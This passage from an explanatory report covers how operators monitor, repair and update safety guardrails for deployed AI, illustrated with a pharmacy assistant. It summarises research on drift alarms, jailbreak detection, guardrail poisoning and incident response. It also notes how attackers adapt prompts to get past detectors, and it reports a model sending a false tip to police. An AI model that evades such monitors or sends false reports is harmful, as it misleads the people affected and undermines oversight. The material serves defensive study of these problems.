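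Planned releases also complicate detection, because the old baseline no longer applies after the pharmacy changes its model or thresholds, and every new baseline brings another chance of error. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows how an operator can make any number of these changes and still state one false-alarm guarantee for the whole period. The operator must calibrate and certify each new version before deploying it, and each certification attempt uses part of a fixed error budget. In one of the paper's tests, the monitor raised an alarm for every harmful change and for none of the benign ones.

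### Alarms that need no new labels

A CUSUM on confirmed violations can react only as fast as the pharmacist's daily reading allows. Guardrail scores are available for every exchange within seconds, and an operator can compare the latest few hundred with a stored set from a normal period. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this comparison on four classifiers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two curves, one for each set, showing the share of scores below any given value.

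Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless traffic and recording the highest value in each. This threshold accounts for repeated checks, but only over streams about as long as those 50. In 694 of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 exchanges, the alarm went off about 40 exchanges after the change on average.

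That is very fast, but Leong had switched the traffic from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The KS monitor reliably detected new material only when it made up at least 20 percent of the traffic. In the same simulation, a CUSUM detected a 4 percent share after about 930 exchanges and a 12 percent share after 88. At 12 percent, the KS monitor detected the change in only 55 percent of runs, after about 1,420 exchanges. Even 4 percent is twenty times the share of violations in the pharmacy's traffic.

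Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off a score monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. An operator should calibrate on its own traffic, including all its customers and languages, rather than on a curated test set. A score alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the guardrail has become less accurate. Someone still has to read exchanges to find out why the scores changed.

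A monitor that tracks one narrow number, such as how often customers mention painkillers, detects a change in that number quickly but may miss everything else. Tracking something broader, such as the overall distribution of the text, can detect more kinds of change but needs more data for each. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off with a monitor that changes what it tracks as evidence comes in.

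Their method works like a series of bets. Before each exchange arrives, software picks a feature that may have become more common, using only earlier exchanges, and stakes part of an imaginary sum on it. The return r is the feature's value in the new exchange minus its average in a stored set of normal exchanges. With λ as the stake, the total evidence M grows or shrinks as follows:

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λ × r)

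The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed and the baseline is exact, no way of choosing features yields an expected gain, and the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α exchanges. Setting 1/α to one million would give the pharmacy no more than about one false alarm a month. With an estimated baseline, the guarantee holds only approximately, but 30 stored examples were enough in the experiments.

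On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Monitors that tracked features suggested by a language model were fastest when the change was narrow and easy to describe. This would suit the pharmacy, because staff would know where to look if an alarm came with the description "customer says the question is for a nursing quiz". But the mathematics assumes that exchanges are independent and that traffic is stable before the change, and harmless questions about a new range of vitamins could set off the alarm as easily as an attack.

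### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, measures errors directly, unlike the alarms in the last few paragraphs. At every step, it repeats the prediction-powered estimate, which uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. It sets the weight of the machine labels using only data from earlier steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

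The monitor averages these estimates over all the steps so far and calculates a lower bound on the true average error rate. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error rate since launch > upper bound on the rate before launch + tolerance

Staff can check this lower bound daily or hourly without raising the risk of a false alarm, whereas an ordinary 95 percent bound is reliable for only one look at the data. The chance that the lower bound ever exceeds the true average stays below a set limit even if the labelling model is bad, although a bad model makes the alarm slower.

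Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. Each step provided one human label and 15 machine labels. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. In separate runs without a harmful change, the share of runs that had raised a false alarm stayed below the target of 0.15 throughout.

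A better labelling model helped more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of the five models tested and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Measured from step 280, that cuts the delay by about a quarter.

Even so, the delay was long, partly because the method tracks the average since monitoring began. If the pharmacy has 300 good days and its error rate then triples for 30 days, the average since launch rises by only 18 percent. A CUSUM reacts much faster because it discards earlier quiet periods. Prediction-powered monitoring is better suited to showing that a service has broken a commitment about its average error rate.

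The pharmacy's missed violations are also too rare to measure well with one human label per step. Tracking precision is a more promising use, because more than half of the pharmacy's activations are mistakes. Its roughly 160 activations a day would fill ten steps of 16, and a pharmacist would label ten of the activations and the judge the other 150.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) estimates errors without new human labels and includes a procedure for repairing the guardrail after an alarm. The method starts with an off-the-shelf safety classifier that labels each exchange safe or unsafe. It adds two probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong under the operator's own policy.

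Each verdict has its own probe because the two verdicts fail in different ways. A wrong "safe" verdict means the classifier missed a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it blocked something harmless. A single linear probe has to use the same combination of the classifier's activations to detect both errors. In all 60 paired comparisons, which covered three classifiers and two datasets, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one.

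The system first uses the probes to correct individual decisions, reversing a classifier's verdict when the estimated chance that it is right falls below one half. This raised agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets, and caught between 29 and 81 percent of the violations that the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless exchanges blocked fell in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three. Agreement with the policy here means agreement with GPT-5-Nano, a language model that judged what the policy required. Its labels matched the datasets' human labels well, with a kappa of 0.84 on one and 0.77 on the other.

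The monitor uses the same estimates to raise alarms. For each type of verdict, it counts how often the estimated chance of being right falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and runs a CUSUM on each of the four counts. Unlike an activation count, these counts can change when an attack gets past the classifier, because the probe may give many of the new "safe" verdicts a low chance of being right. Nobody has to label anything until an alarm goes off. However, the counts won't change if the probe also misses the attack.

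To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu fed recorded exchanges to Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier from Meta. After 2,000 normal exchanges, they mixed in material from one category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had kept out of the probes' training. They raised its share steadily from zero to 30 percent over the next 19,000 exchanges. They ran ten such campaigns ten times each, and the monitor detected all of them. The median share at the first alarm was 11.5 percent, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3 to 15.8 percent. Two more campaigns used harmless material that the classifier wrongly blocked. These also set off the alarm in every run, at a median share of 5.7 percent.

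An attack that makes up 11.5 percent of traffic is nearly sixty times the pharmacy's usual share of violations. A smaller, steady attack might also trigger the alarm in time, because a CUSUM accumulates evidence, but the experiment didn't test one.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. The monitor alarmed in 14 of 90 runs on normal traffic, within the 30 percent that its designers allowed. The pharmacy handles 19,000 exchanges in about 14 hours, so at that rate it would get a false alarm about twice a week. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. A simple KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaign runs, at a median share of 13.4 percent, and gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs. The new monitor was slightly faster, but what happens after the alarm is a stronger reason to use the method.

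### Repair after the alarm

When the alarm goes off, the operator labels 300 fresh exchanges with the same mix of normal and new material, and refits the two probes. The operator then tests the new version on a separate set of 300 labelled exchanges, and accepts it if recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points since before the drift and the share of harmless exchanges blocked has risen by no more than 5 points. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 and tries again, up to four times. After that, the remaining option is to retrain the classifier itself.

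Of 100 drift episodes, 79 ended with an accepted repair, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, which would take a reviewer ten hours at a minute each. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the budget and kept adding labels until they ran out of suitable data, 87 episodes ended with an accepted repair. The other 13 did not, even with 1,800 to 3,700 labels.

An update could be accepted as a repair without fixing anything, as long as the system remained within 5 points of its old standard. Of the 79 accepted repairs, recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test was also imprecise, because recall measured on 300 exchanges had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. The result is good evidence that the procedure usually keeps a drifting guardrail within a stated tolerance, but weaker evidence that it restores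 performance lost to drift.

Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier on one episode that no probe update had fixed. Recall rose by about 6 points, but in four of five attempts the retrained classifier blocked too many harmless exchanges until they refitted the probe as well. On a larger test set, the original classifier with a refitted probe also passed, so retraining may not have been necessary.

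After repeated repairs, the monitor can come to treat attacks as normal traffic, which is a more serious weakness. In five further tests, one campaign followed another on the same system, and after each repair the monitor took the new mix of traffic as its baseline. The five sequences achieved 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs. Three ended when no update passed. In the other two, the next campaign set off no alarm because the baseline already contained so much attack material that the counts didn't change. In the longest sequence, attacks made up more than half of the baseline. The pharmacy could avoid this by keeping a baseline from before the first attack and continuing to review a random sample even when there is no alarm.

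All of this drift was simulated. Each campaign was one category from an existing dataset, added on a fixed schedule, whereas real attackers change their wording when a guardrail stops them. The data were in English and each exchange was separate, so the tests did not cover customers writing in Polish or a dangerous request spread over several messages. The alarm and repair tests used only Llama-Guard-3.

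The method also requires access to the classifier's internals. An operator has this access if it runs an open classifier on its own machines, but usually not if it rents a guardrail from a cloud company. A rented guardrail may return a score, but this is a poor substitute. On one of the two datasets, probes that used Llama-Guard-3's internal values detected 35 percent of the violations it had missed, while probes that used only its score detected 10 percent.

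## How a failing guardrail is repaired and updated

Refitting a guardrail's probes, as Sandoval and Topcu did, helps only if the fault is in how the guardrail scores text. When the pharmacy's assistant told a customer she could double her painkiller dose, the fault might have been in the policy, the threshold, the classifier, the assistant's prompt or the tool that searches medicine leaflets.

Customers will keep asking about missed doses while staff look for the cause. As a stopgap, the pharmacy can hold back every answer on that subject until a pharmacist approves it.

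### Finding the fault

An engineer starts by reproducing the failure. According to the log, version 5 of the output check scored the answer 0.64 against a threshold of 0.70, so running the stored text through version 5 should give 0.64 again. A different score would suggest that the log records the wrong version or that the check received only part of the text. The engineer also asks the assistant the customer's question 50 times, using the original model and prompt versions, because the dangerous answer may appear only occasionally. Rewording the question, translating it into Polish and asking about a different medicine help show how far the problem extends.

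| Fault | Evidence that points to it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pharmacists disagree about whether the answer is forbidden | Rewrite the dosing rule and relabel old examples |
| Threshold | Many violations score just below 0.70, and few harmless answers do | Lower the threshold |
| Classifier | Clear violations score no higher than harmless answers | Add training examples and retrain |
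| Assistant's prompt | The prompt tells the assistant to answer every question directly | Change the prompt |
| Tool | The search returned the leaflet for another medicine | Repair the search |

An incident can have several of these causes. If the pharmacy changes only the prompt, the assistant may stop giving this answer, but the guardrail would still miss a similar answer.

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would block the exchange that scored 0.64, along with the rest of the 3,000 logged exchanges that passed with scores between 0.60 and 0.70. If 100 of these are violations, the change would raise recall from 90 to 95 percent but add 2,900 false blocks, nearly doubling their total. As with an alarm threshold, the pharmacy should choose the setting using its own traffic, not the curated prompts that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns about.

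Suppose the engineers find that the classifier's training examples include many questions about maximum doses but almost none about missed doses. They add examples of both forbidden and permitted answers about missed doses and retrain the classifier as version 6.

### Keeping the test separate from the fix

Reviewers have collected 60 missed violations on this subject. If the engineers train version 6 on all 60 and then test it on the same 60, it could pass by memorising them, so the engineers need to set some aside for testing before training starts.

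A random split isn't enough if many of the examples are alike. If 40 of the 60 copy a phrasing from one popular video, a random split will put copies on both sides, and the test will mostly measure whether version 6 recognises that phrasing. All the copies should go on the same side.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing a detector on the datasets it was trained on can inflate its score, even when the test examples are new. He trained probes to detect attacks using 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless message. With one model, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he held out whole datasets for testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. A detector can do well on familiar datasets by learning,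 for instance, that text formatted like an office email is harmless.

### Uber's update process

Pal and colleagues describe how Uber keeps these two groups of examples apart in production. Uber's guardrail is a judge model that reads a list of what each agent may and may not do, so most repairs change the list rather than the model. For every exchange, the system logs much the same fields as the pharmacy does, including the policy version and the final outcome. A new feature, a new attack, a shift in traffic or a confirmed error can start an investigation, but none of them automatically changes the live policy.

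A stronger judge model labels production examples by reading the exchange and the agent's list, without seeing the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of cases where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake. Uber does not count a disagreement as an error until someone has reviewed it.

Some confirmed errors go into a discovery pool. A separate program groups them and suggests edits to a draft copy of the policy, but it can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or edit the live policy. Related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign stay together, either in the discovery pool or in the test set.

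The draft must then meet preset standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on three sets of held-out examples:

- The golden set contains clear-cut cases that every version should get right.
- The adversarial set contains jailbreaks, other attacks and difficult borderline cases.
- The production set contains examples sampled from live traffic.

A draft that stops every attack by refusing ordinary customers would fail on the production set. A draft that passes all three sets goes to a human reviewer. It then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and later blocks messages for a limited share of traffic before taking over completely. Uber uses the same frozen copy of the policy at every stage. If performance gets worse, staff stop the rollout and keep or restore the previous copy. Pal and colleagues store policies as configuration, separate from the software that runs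 the model, so they can change one agent's policy without redeploying everything.

They tested the approach on a benchmark of mostly synthetic messages for four agents, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main comparison covered 2,000 messages, about half of which the guardrail should have blocked. The messages it should have blocked included attacks and harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking the travel agent to pay a bill.

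| What the judge model received | Accuracy | Forbidden messages approved | Legitimate messages blocked | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| A list of permitted requests | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| The permitted list after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
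| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The forbidden list did badly on its own because it mainly describes attacks, and a polite request meant for another agent isn't an attack. Using the forbidden list together with the permitted list reduced the number of wrongly approved messages but more than doubled false blocks.

The revision in the third row used errors from the benchmark itself, so the 95.9 percent could partly reflect tuning to the test. To check this, Pal and colleagues split the benchmark into three parts and tested each version of the list on a part they had not used to develop it. Accuracy rose from 91.9 percent to 96.1 percent after one revision and 96.7 percent after two. This is good evidence that the first revision helped. But the three parts came from one benchmark, built partly from templates, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble new traffic.

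Uber reports a false-block rate below 1 percent and a false-allow rate below 2 percent in production across various agents. It gives no sample sizes, and the meaning of the false-allow rate depends heavily on its denominator. On the benchmark, the equivalent rate is the share of forbidden messages that the guardrail approved. If Uber calculates its production rate the same way, its guardrail catches over 98 percent of violations, although the same model approved 15 percent of generic attacks in an earlier test. If the rate is a share of all traffic, the pharmacy would meet the 2 percent standard with no guardrail, because only 0.2 percent of its exchanges break the policy.

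The threat model covers an outsider who sends messages through the agent's public interface. It excludes tampered tools, poisoned memory, compromised internal components and instructions hidden in documents the agent reads. The guardrail does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions, and the results do not show that it protects against attacks spread over several messages.

Pal and colleagues also had other language models attack the guardrail, giving them different amounts of inside knowledge. Even when the most capable attacker had the exact list of permitted requests, the guardrail blocked over 85 percent of its attacks. But the attacking models refused to write between 17 and 71 percent of the opening attacks, so a determined person might do better.

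### Comparing the old and new versions

A simple check before any release is to run the same requests through both versions and count how many outcomes change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose this statistic for deployed language-model systems:

outcome-change rate = requests with a different outcome / all requests tested

A guardrail's possible outcomes might be pass, block, mask and reroute. If the pharmacy runs 2,000 labelled test requests through versions 5 and 6 and the outcome changes for 46 of them, the rate of change is 2.3 percent.

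| Change from version 5 to version 6 | Violations | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to block | 20 | 14 |
| Block to pass | 3 | 9 |

Version 6 corrects 29 of version 5's errors but gets 17 decisions wrong that version 5 got right. Overall accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show the 17 new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these errors negative flips. The pharmacy should first review the three violations that now pass. If one of them concerns a child's dose, the pharmacy might reject version 6 despite its higher overall accuracy.

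The rate doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Abbas and colleagues point out that it also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, both versions of an application might answer a dosing question, one safely and the other dangerously. The researchers recommend also scoring answers for correctness, and testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh set that reflects changes in traffic.

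Some changes after an update are just noise. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ran each of two language models twice on the same multiple-choice questions, batched differently each time. Between 0.7 and 0.95 percent of the answers changed, even though the models were the same. At that rate, 14 to 19 of the pharmacy's 46 changes would have appeared without any update. The pharmacy could measure the noise in its own system by running version 5 twice and comparing the results.

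The same study shows why repairing one rule calls for testing all the others. Usama and Qadir further trained general language models, rather than guardrails, on narrow subjects. After training on medical questions, one model changed 22.1 percent of its answers to medical questions and 9.9 percent of its answers to everything else. Its accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 percent of those answers switched between right and wrong. Training the new version to reproduce the old one's answers on a sample of unlabelled prompts reduced changes outside the intended subject by a factor of three to seven in the main tests. The pharmacy's engineers could try something similar with ordinary exchanges about parcels and opening hours.

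Comparing two versions of a guardrail on live traffic requires far fewer labels than measuring the recall of either. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) explains that a request on which both versions agree adds nothing to the difference between their error rates, whatever its correct label, so reviewers need to label only the requests on which the versions disagree.

Suppose version 6 runs in shadow mode for a week, and its decisions differ from version 5's on 300 of about 230,000 exchanges. A pharmacist can read all 300 in five hours. She finds that version 6 catches 28 violations that version 5 missed and misses two that version 5 caught. It also removes 173 false blocks and adds 97. On net, version 6 would have caught 26 more violations and blocked 76 fewer harmless exchanges that week. The pharmacy still doesn't know how many violations both versions missed, but it has good evidence that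 version 6 is better.

### Releasing the new version in stages

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out a release sequence much like Uber's: an offline check, shadow traffic, a canary (a release to a small share of traffic) and full promotion. Shadow mode can reveal problems that offline tests miss. In a case study of software updates for embodied agents, such as robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found an average of 17 cases of policy-related drift per run that appeared only in the shadow stage. Eight cases of unstable retries per run also appeared only there.

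A limited rollout shows how customers react to the new version's decisions, which they never see in shadow mode, but it has to run for a while. If the pharmacy gives version 6 to 5 percent of customers for one day, it will handle about 1,700 exchanges and fire about eight times. If the number of false blocks doubled, it would fire about 13 times, and the increase could easily be chance. One day is enough to reveal a version that blocks a tenth of all messages, but the pharmacy needs a longer trial or the review of disagreements to find subtler faults.

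The old and new versions of the guardrail should run at the same time, each on randomly chosen customers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that traffic can shift during the comparison, and that the drift that prompted an update can also corrupt the new version. If a pharmacy compared version 6 this week with version 5 last week, the start of flu season could look like an effect of the update. Assigning versions by customer instead of by exchange also prevents someone from getting a different version when they retry a blocked question.

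The pharmacy should decide beforehand what would make it roll back, such as a confirmed dangerous answer that version 5 would have stopped. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, not just the model. If version 6 came with a new threshold and a new prompt, restoring only the old classifier would create an untested combination. Rolling back also brings back the original fault, so the pharmacist would have to resume checking answers about missed doses.

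### Keeping the case as a permanent test

Once the fix is live, the pharmacy adds the painkiller case to its regression set, a permanent collection of tests that every later version of the guardrail must pass. It removes the customer's details and rewrites her message so that it can keep the case after deleting the original text. It also records the expected decision and the policy version, because a later policy might permit an answer that this one forbids.

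The pharmacy should add tests with several phrasings and a few medicines, since a future version might catch this wording and miss another. It should also test harmless requests that look similar, such as a customer asking where the leaflet discusses missed doses. Otherwise, a guardrail could pass by blocking every message that mentions a painkiller.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* warns that repeated use exhausts a fixed test suite, such as a regression set. If the pharmacy picks 20 updates because each did well on the same 2,000 requests, it is fitting the guardrail to those requests. Usama and Qadir make the same point about their own tests. Once a test set has influenced which version an operator releases, later versions depend on it too, and any guarantees for those versions require fresh traffic or a stricter standard. The old set remains useful for checking that known failures haven't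 returned, including after the provider changes its model.

### Retraining on the guardrail's own labels

Uber's process relies on people to label errors and approve changes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a jailbreak detector could keep up with new attacks without new human labels.

Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. The researchers collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from a pool of 76 exploits on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. Exploits that were popular or rising quickly were more likely to be drawn. The researchers then added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

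Researchers first trained a detector on a month of human-labelled data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. They then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and they trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1 percent, weekly self-training cut misses over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

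Self-training works as long as attacks change slowly. A slightly altered jailbreak still resembles the old ones, so the detector labels it correctly, and training on it helps the next version recognise further alterations. If a completely new technique appears, the detector labels it harmless. The next version then trains on that wrong label, and each retraining can reinforce the mistake.

The method also needs a good starting point. When it started with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught 97.5 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false positive rate, while a detector that was never retrained caught 98.0 percent. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3 percent, the self-trained detector caught more, 97.3 percent compared with 95.5 percent. These comparisons come from single runs, so the small difference at 1 percent could be due to chance.

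The pharmacy's guardrail would be a poor source of training labels. About one prompt in six in the study was a jailbreak, so a false positive rate of 0.1 percent yields about 20 wrong "jailbreak" labels and nearly 3,900 right ones. At the pharmacy, 2,994 of the 4,794 activations are false blocks, and training the next version on those labels would teach it to repeat the errors.

To detect new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which needs no labels or training. It looks for prompts that got a harmful response and uses a language model to separate the possible jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. It then combines the possible jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model. It flags the prompt if the responses contain at least five types of harm, because a reusable jailbreak should work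 with almost any request, however it is worded.

On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, at a 1 percent false positive rate. Self-training did better on that dataset, but active monitoring did much better on two automated attacks that were not in it. It caught 51 percent of the prompts that produced harmful responses for one attack and 79 percent for the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 percent. An analyst could review what active monitoring flags and add the confirmed cases to the detector's training data.

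The study's largest limitation is that its attackers don't adapt to the detector. Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it passes, and self-training would then label that prompt harmless. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks. The simulated jailbreaks also reuse a small pool of exploits, which gives the detector many chances to learn each one.

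### Later tests of rapid updates

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. In tests with successive waves of unfamiliar jailbreaks, it reached its best performance after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2, and kept its performance on familiar prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method that monitors incoming attacks and signals when their mix has changed enough to call for recalibration or investigation.

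An alarm for unusual prompts won't help if prompts for a new kind of harm look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in plain language. The alarm never went off, so the guardrail never adapted to either kind.

Ming and colleagues describe a different system, which the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial guardrail. Sangfor's security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system checks them and keeps mainly those that are difficult for the current guardrail. Some of the harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones, such as a request for advice on avoiding gambling rather than for help with it. The system then trains a new guardrail from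 the original base model, using the examples kept from all previous rounds.

The new version can be released if its F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Each round compares the new version only with the one just before it, so small losses could add up, but scores on earlier threats stayed high over six rounds. The score on each of the six general safety tests ended no more than a quarter of a point below where it started.

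Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The threats had got past a guardrail in real use, so these results are stronger evidence than a simulation. But the F1 scores come from Sangfor's own test sets and don't measure how many attacks the updated guardrail still misses in live traffic.

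### When attackers supply the examples

If a guardrail learns from live traffic, attackers can influence what it learns. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), an attacker might try to make the guardrail block a harmless subject or let harmful requests through. *WAPP* (2026) studies a similar problem in firewalls that learn their rules from web traffic, and tests a defense that filters out untrusted traffic before the learning starts.

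Suppose the pharmacy collects 500 appeals against blocked messages, and one person sent 300 of them, all arguing that questions about doubling a dose are harmless. A program that looks for common complaints would suggest loosening the dosing rule. Uber guards against this by removing duplicates, recording where each example came from and limiting how many can come from one source. If the pharmacy accepted at most five appeals from each account, and nobody else had sent more than five, that person's share would fall from 60 percent to about 2 percent.

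Someone with 60 accounts could still submit all 300 appeals. Reviewers should group appeals with similar wording, even when they come from different accounts, and a pharmacist should judge whether the blocked answers were safe. Sangfor could save staff time by letting its system start updates automatically, but Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison.

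## How a warning becomes an incident report inside the organisation

Retraining a guardrail protects future customers who ask about a missed dose, but it doesn't help those who have already received a dangerous answer. To help them, the pharmacy has to notice a warning, judge how serious it is, stop the failure and find out who received the answers.

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents, and three guides now cover much of the process. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a group known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, includes a report template, a severity rule and sample response times. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers roles, evidence and containment in more detail. The newest guide is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super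 Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

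The OWASP and CoSAI guides define incidents broadly, but their detailed procedures mostly deal with attacks. CoSAI's six sample playbooks cover threats such as poisoned data, prompt injection and stolen cloud credentials. None covers a customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer, so the pharmacy has to adapt them.

### Where warnings come from

| Source | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
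|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Sudden changes in anything the operator counts | Violations that neither the guardrail nor the judge recognises |
| Sampled reviews | Violations that nobody complained about | Rare violations |
| User complaints | Refusals, lost orders, rude answers | Bad advice that the user believed |
| Staff | Odd cases that fit no category | Mistakes that staff fear being blamed for |
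| Outside researchers and bug bounties | Repeatable ways past a guardrail | Failures that require no trick |
| Threat intelligence | Jailbreaks and stolen logins that people discuss or sell online | Methods that attackers keep to themselves |
| People who don't use the product | Harm that happens outside the conversation | Harm they can't trace to an AI system |

A bug bounty mostly finds the kinds of problems it rewards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Anthropic also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks and for leaked access keys. A similar programme at the pharmacy might uncover a way to extract customer records,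 but nobody would earn a bounty for reporting that the assistant misread a leaflet.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. Security channels may therefore miss most failures. Those incidents all reached the press and predate ChatGPT, so the share may differ for today's chatbots.

The people an AI system harms may not be its users. In July 2026 a model from Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. For the pharmacy, that could be a telephone number that doctors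 and relatives can find without logging in.

### Events, near misses and incidents

An event is anything worth recording, such as an alarm or a complaint. An incident is a failure that caused harm, or could easily have caused it, and that meets a threshold the operator set beforehand. A near miss is a failure that was stopped or fell short of the threshold. An answer telling a customer to double her painkiller dose is a near miss if the pharmacy's output check blocks it, and an incident if she receives it, even if she never takes the tablets.

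NIST, NSA and CISA use a narrower term, "control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits on its task or weaken human oversight. The agencies don't treat an action as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker directed it through a prompt injection. They define a control near miss as an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an assistant cancelled a prescription unasked and without the required approval, that would probably be a control incident. The painkiller answer fits the definition less well, because the assistant was replying to a customer's question.

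OWASP defines an AI incident much more broadly, as any event in which a system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". All 200 missed violations in an ordinary month at the pharmacy could qualify, and so could the 2,994 false blocks. Nobody could investigate them all properly, so the pharmacy needs a scale:

| Level | Test | Example | Contain within |
|---|---|---|---|
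| Event | No realistic route to harm | The assistant recommends a rival's shampoo | No deadline |
| Near miss | Serious harm was realistic, but something stopped it | Only the output check stops a child's dose that is ten times too high | Review within a week |
| 1: Low | Minor harm that the pharmacy can reverse | The assistant promises a refund that the pharmacy doesn't offer | Two working days |
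| 2: Medium | Limited harm to a few people | A customer sees someone else's delivery address | Four hours |
| 3: High | Serious harm to one person, or a failure that could readily have caused it | The assistant tells one customer to double her dose | One hour |
| 4: Critical | Serious harm to several people, or a serious danger that is still spreading | Hundreds of customers get similar dosing advice | 15 minutes |

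Even a low-level incident can be expensive. OWASP reports that Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

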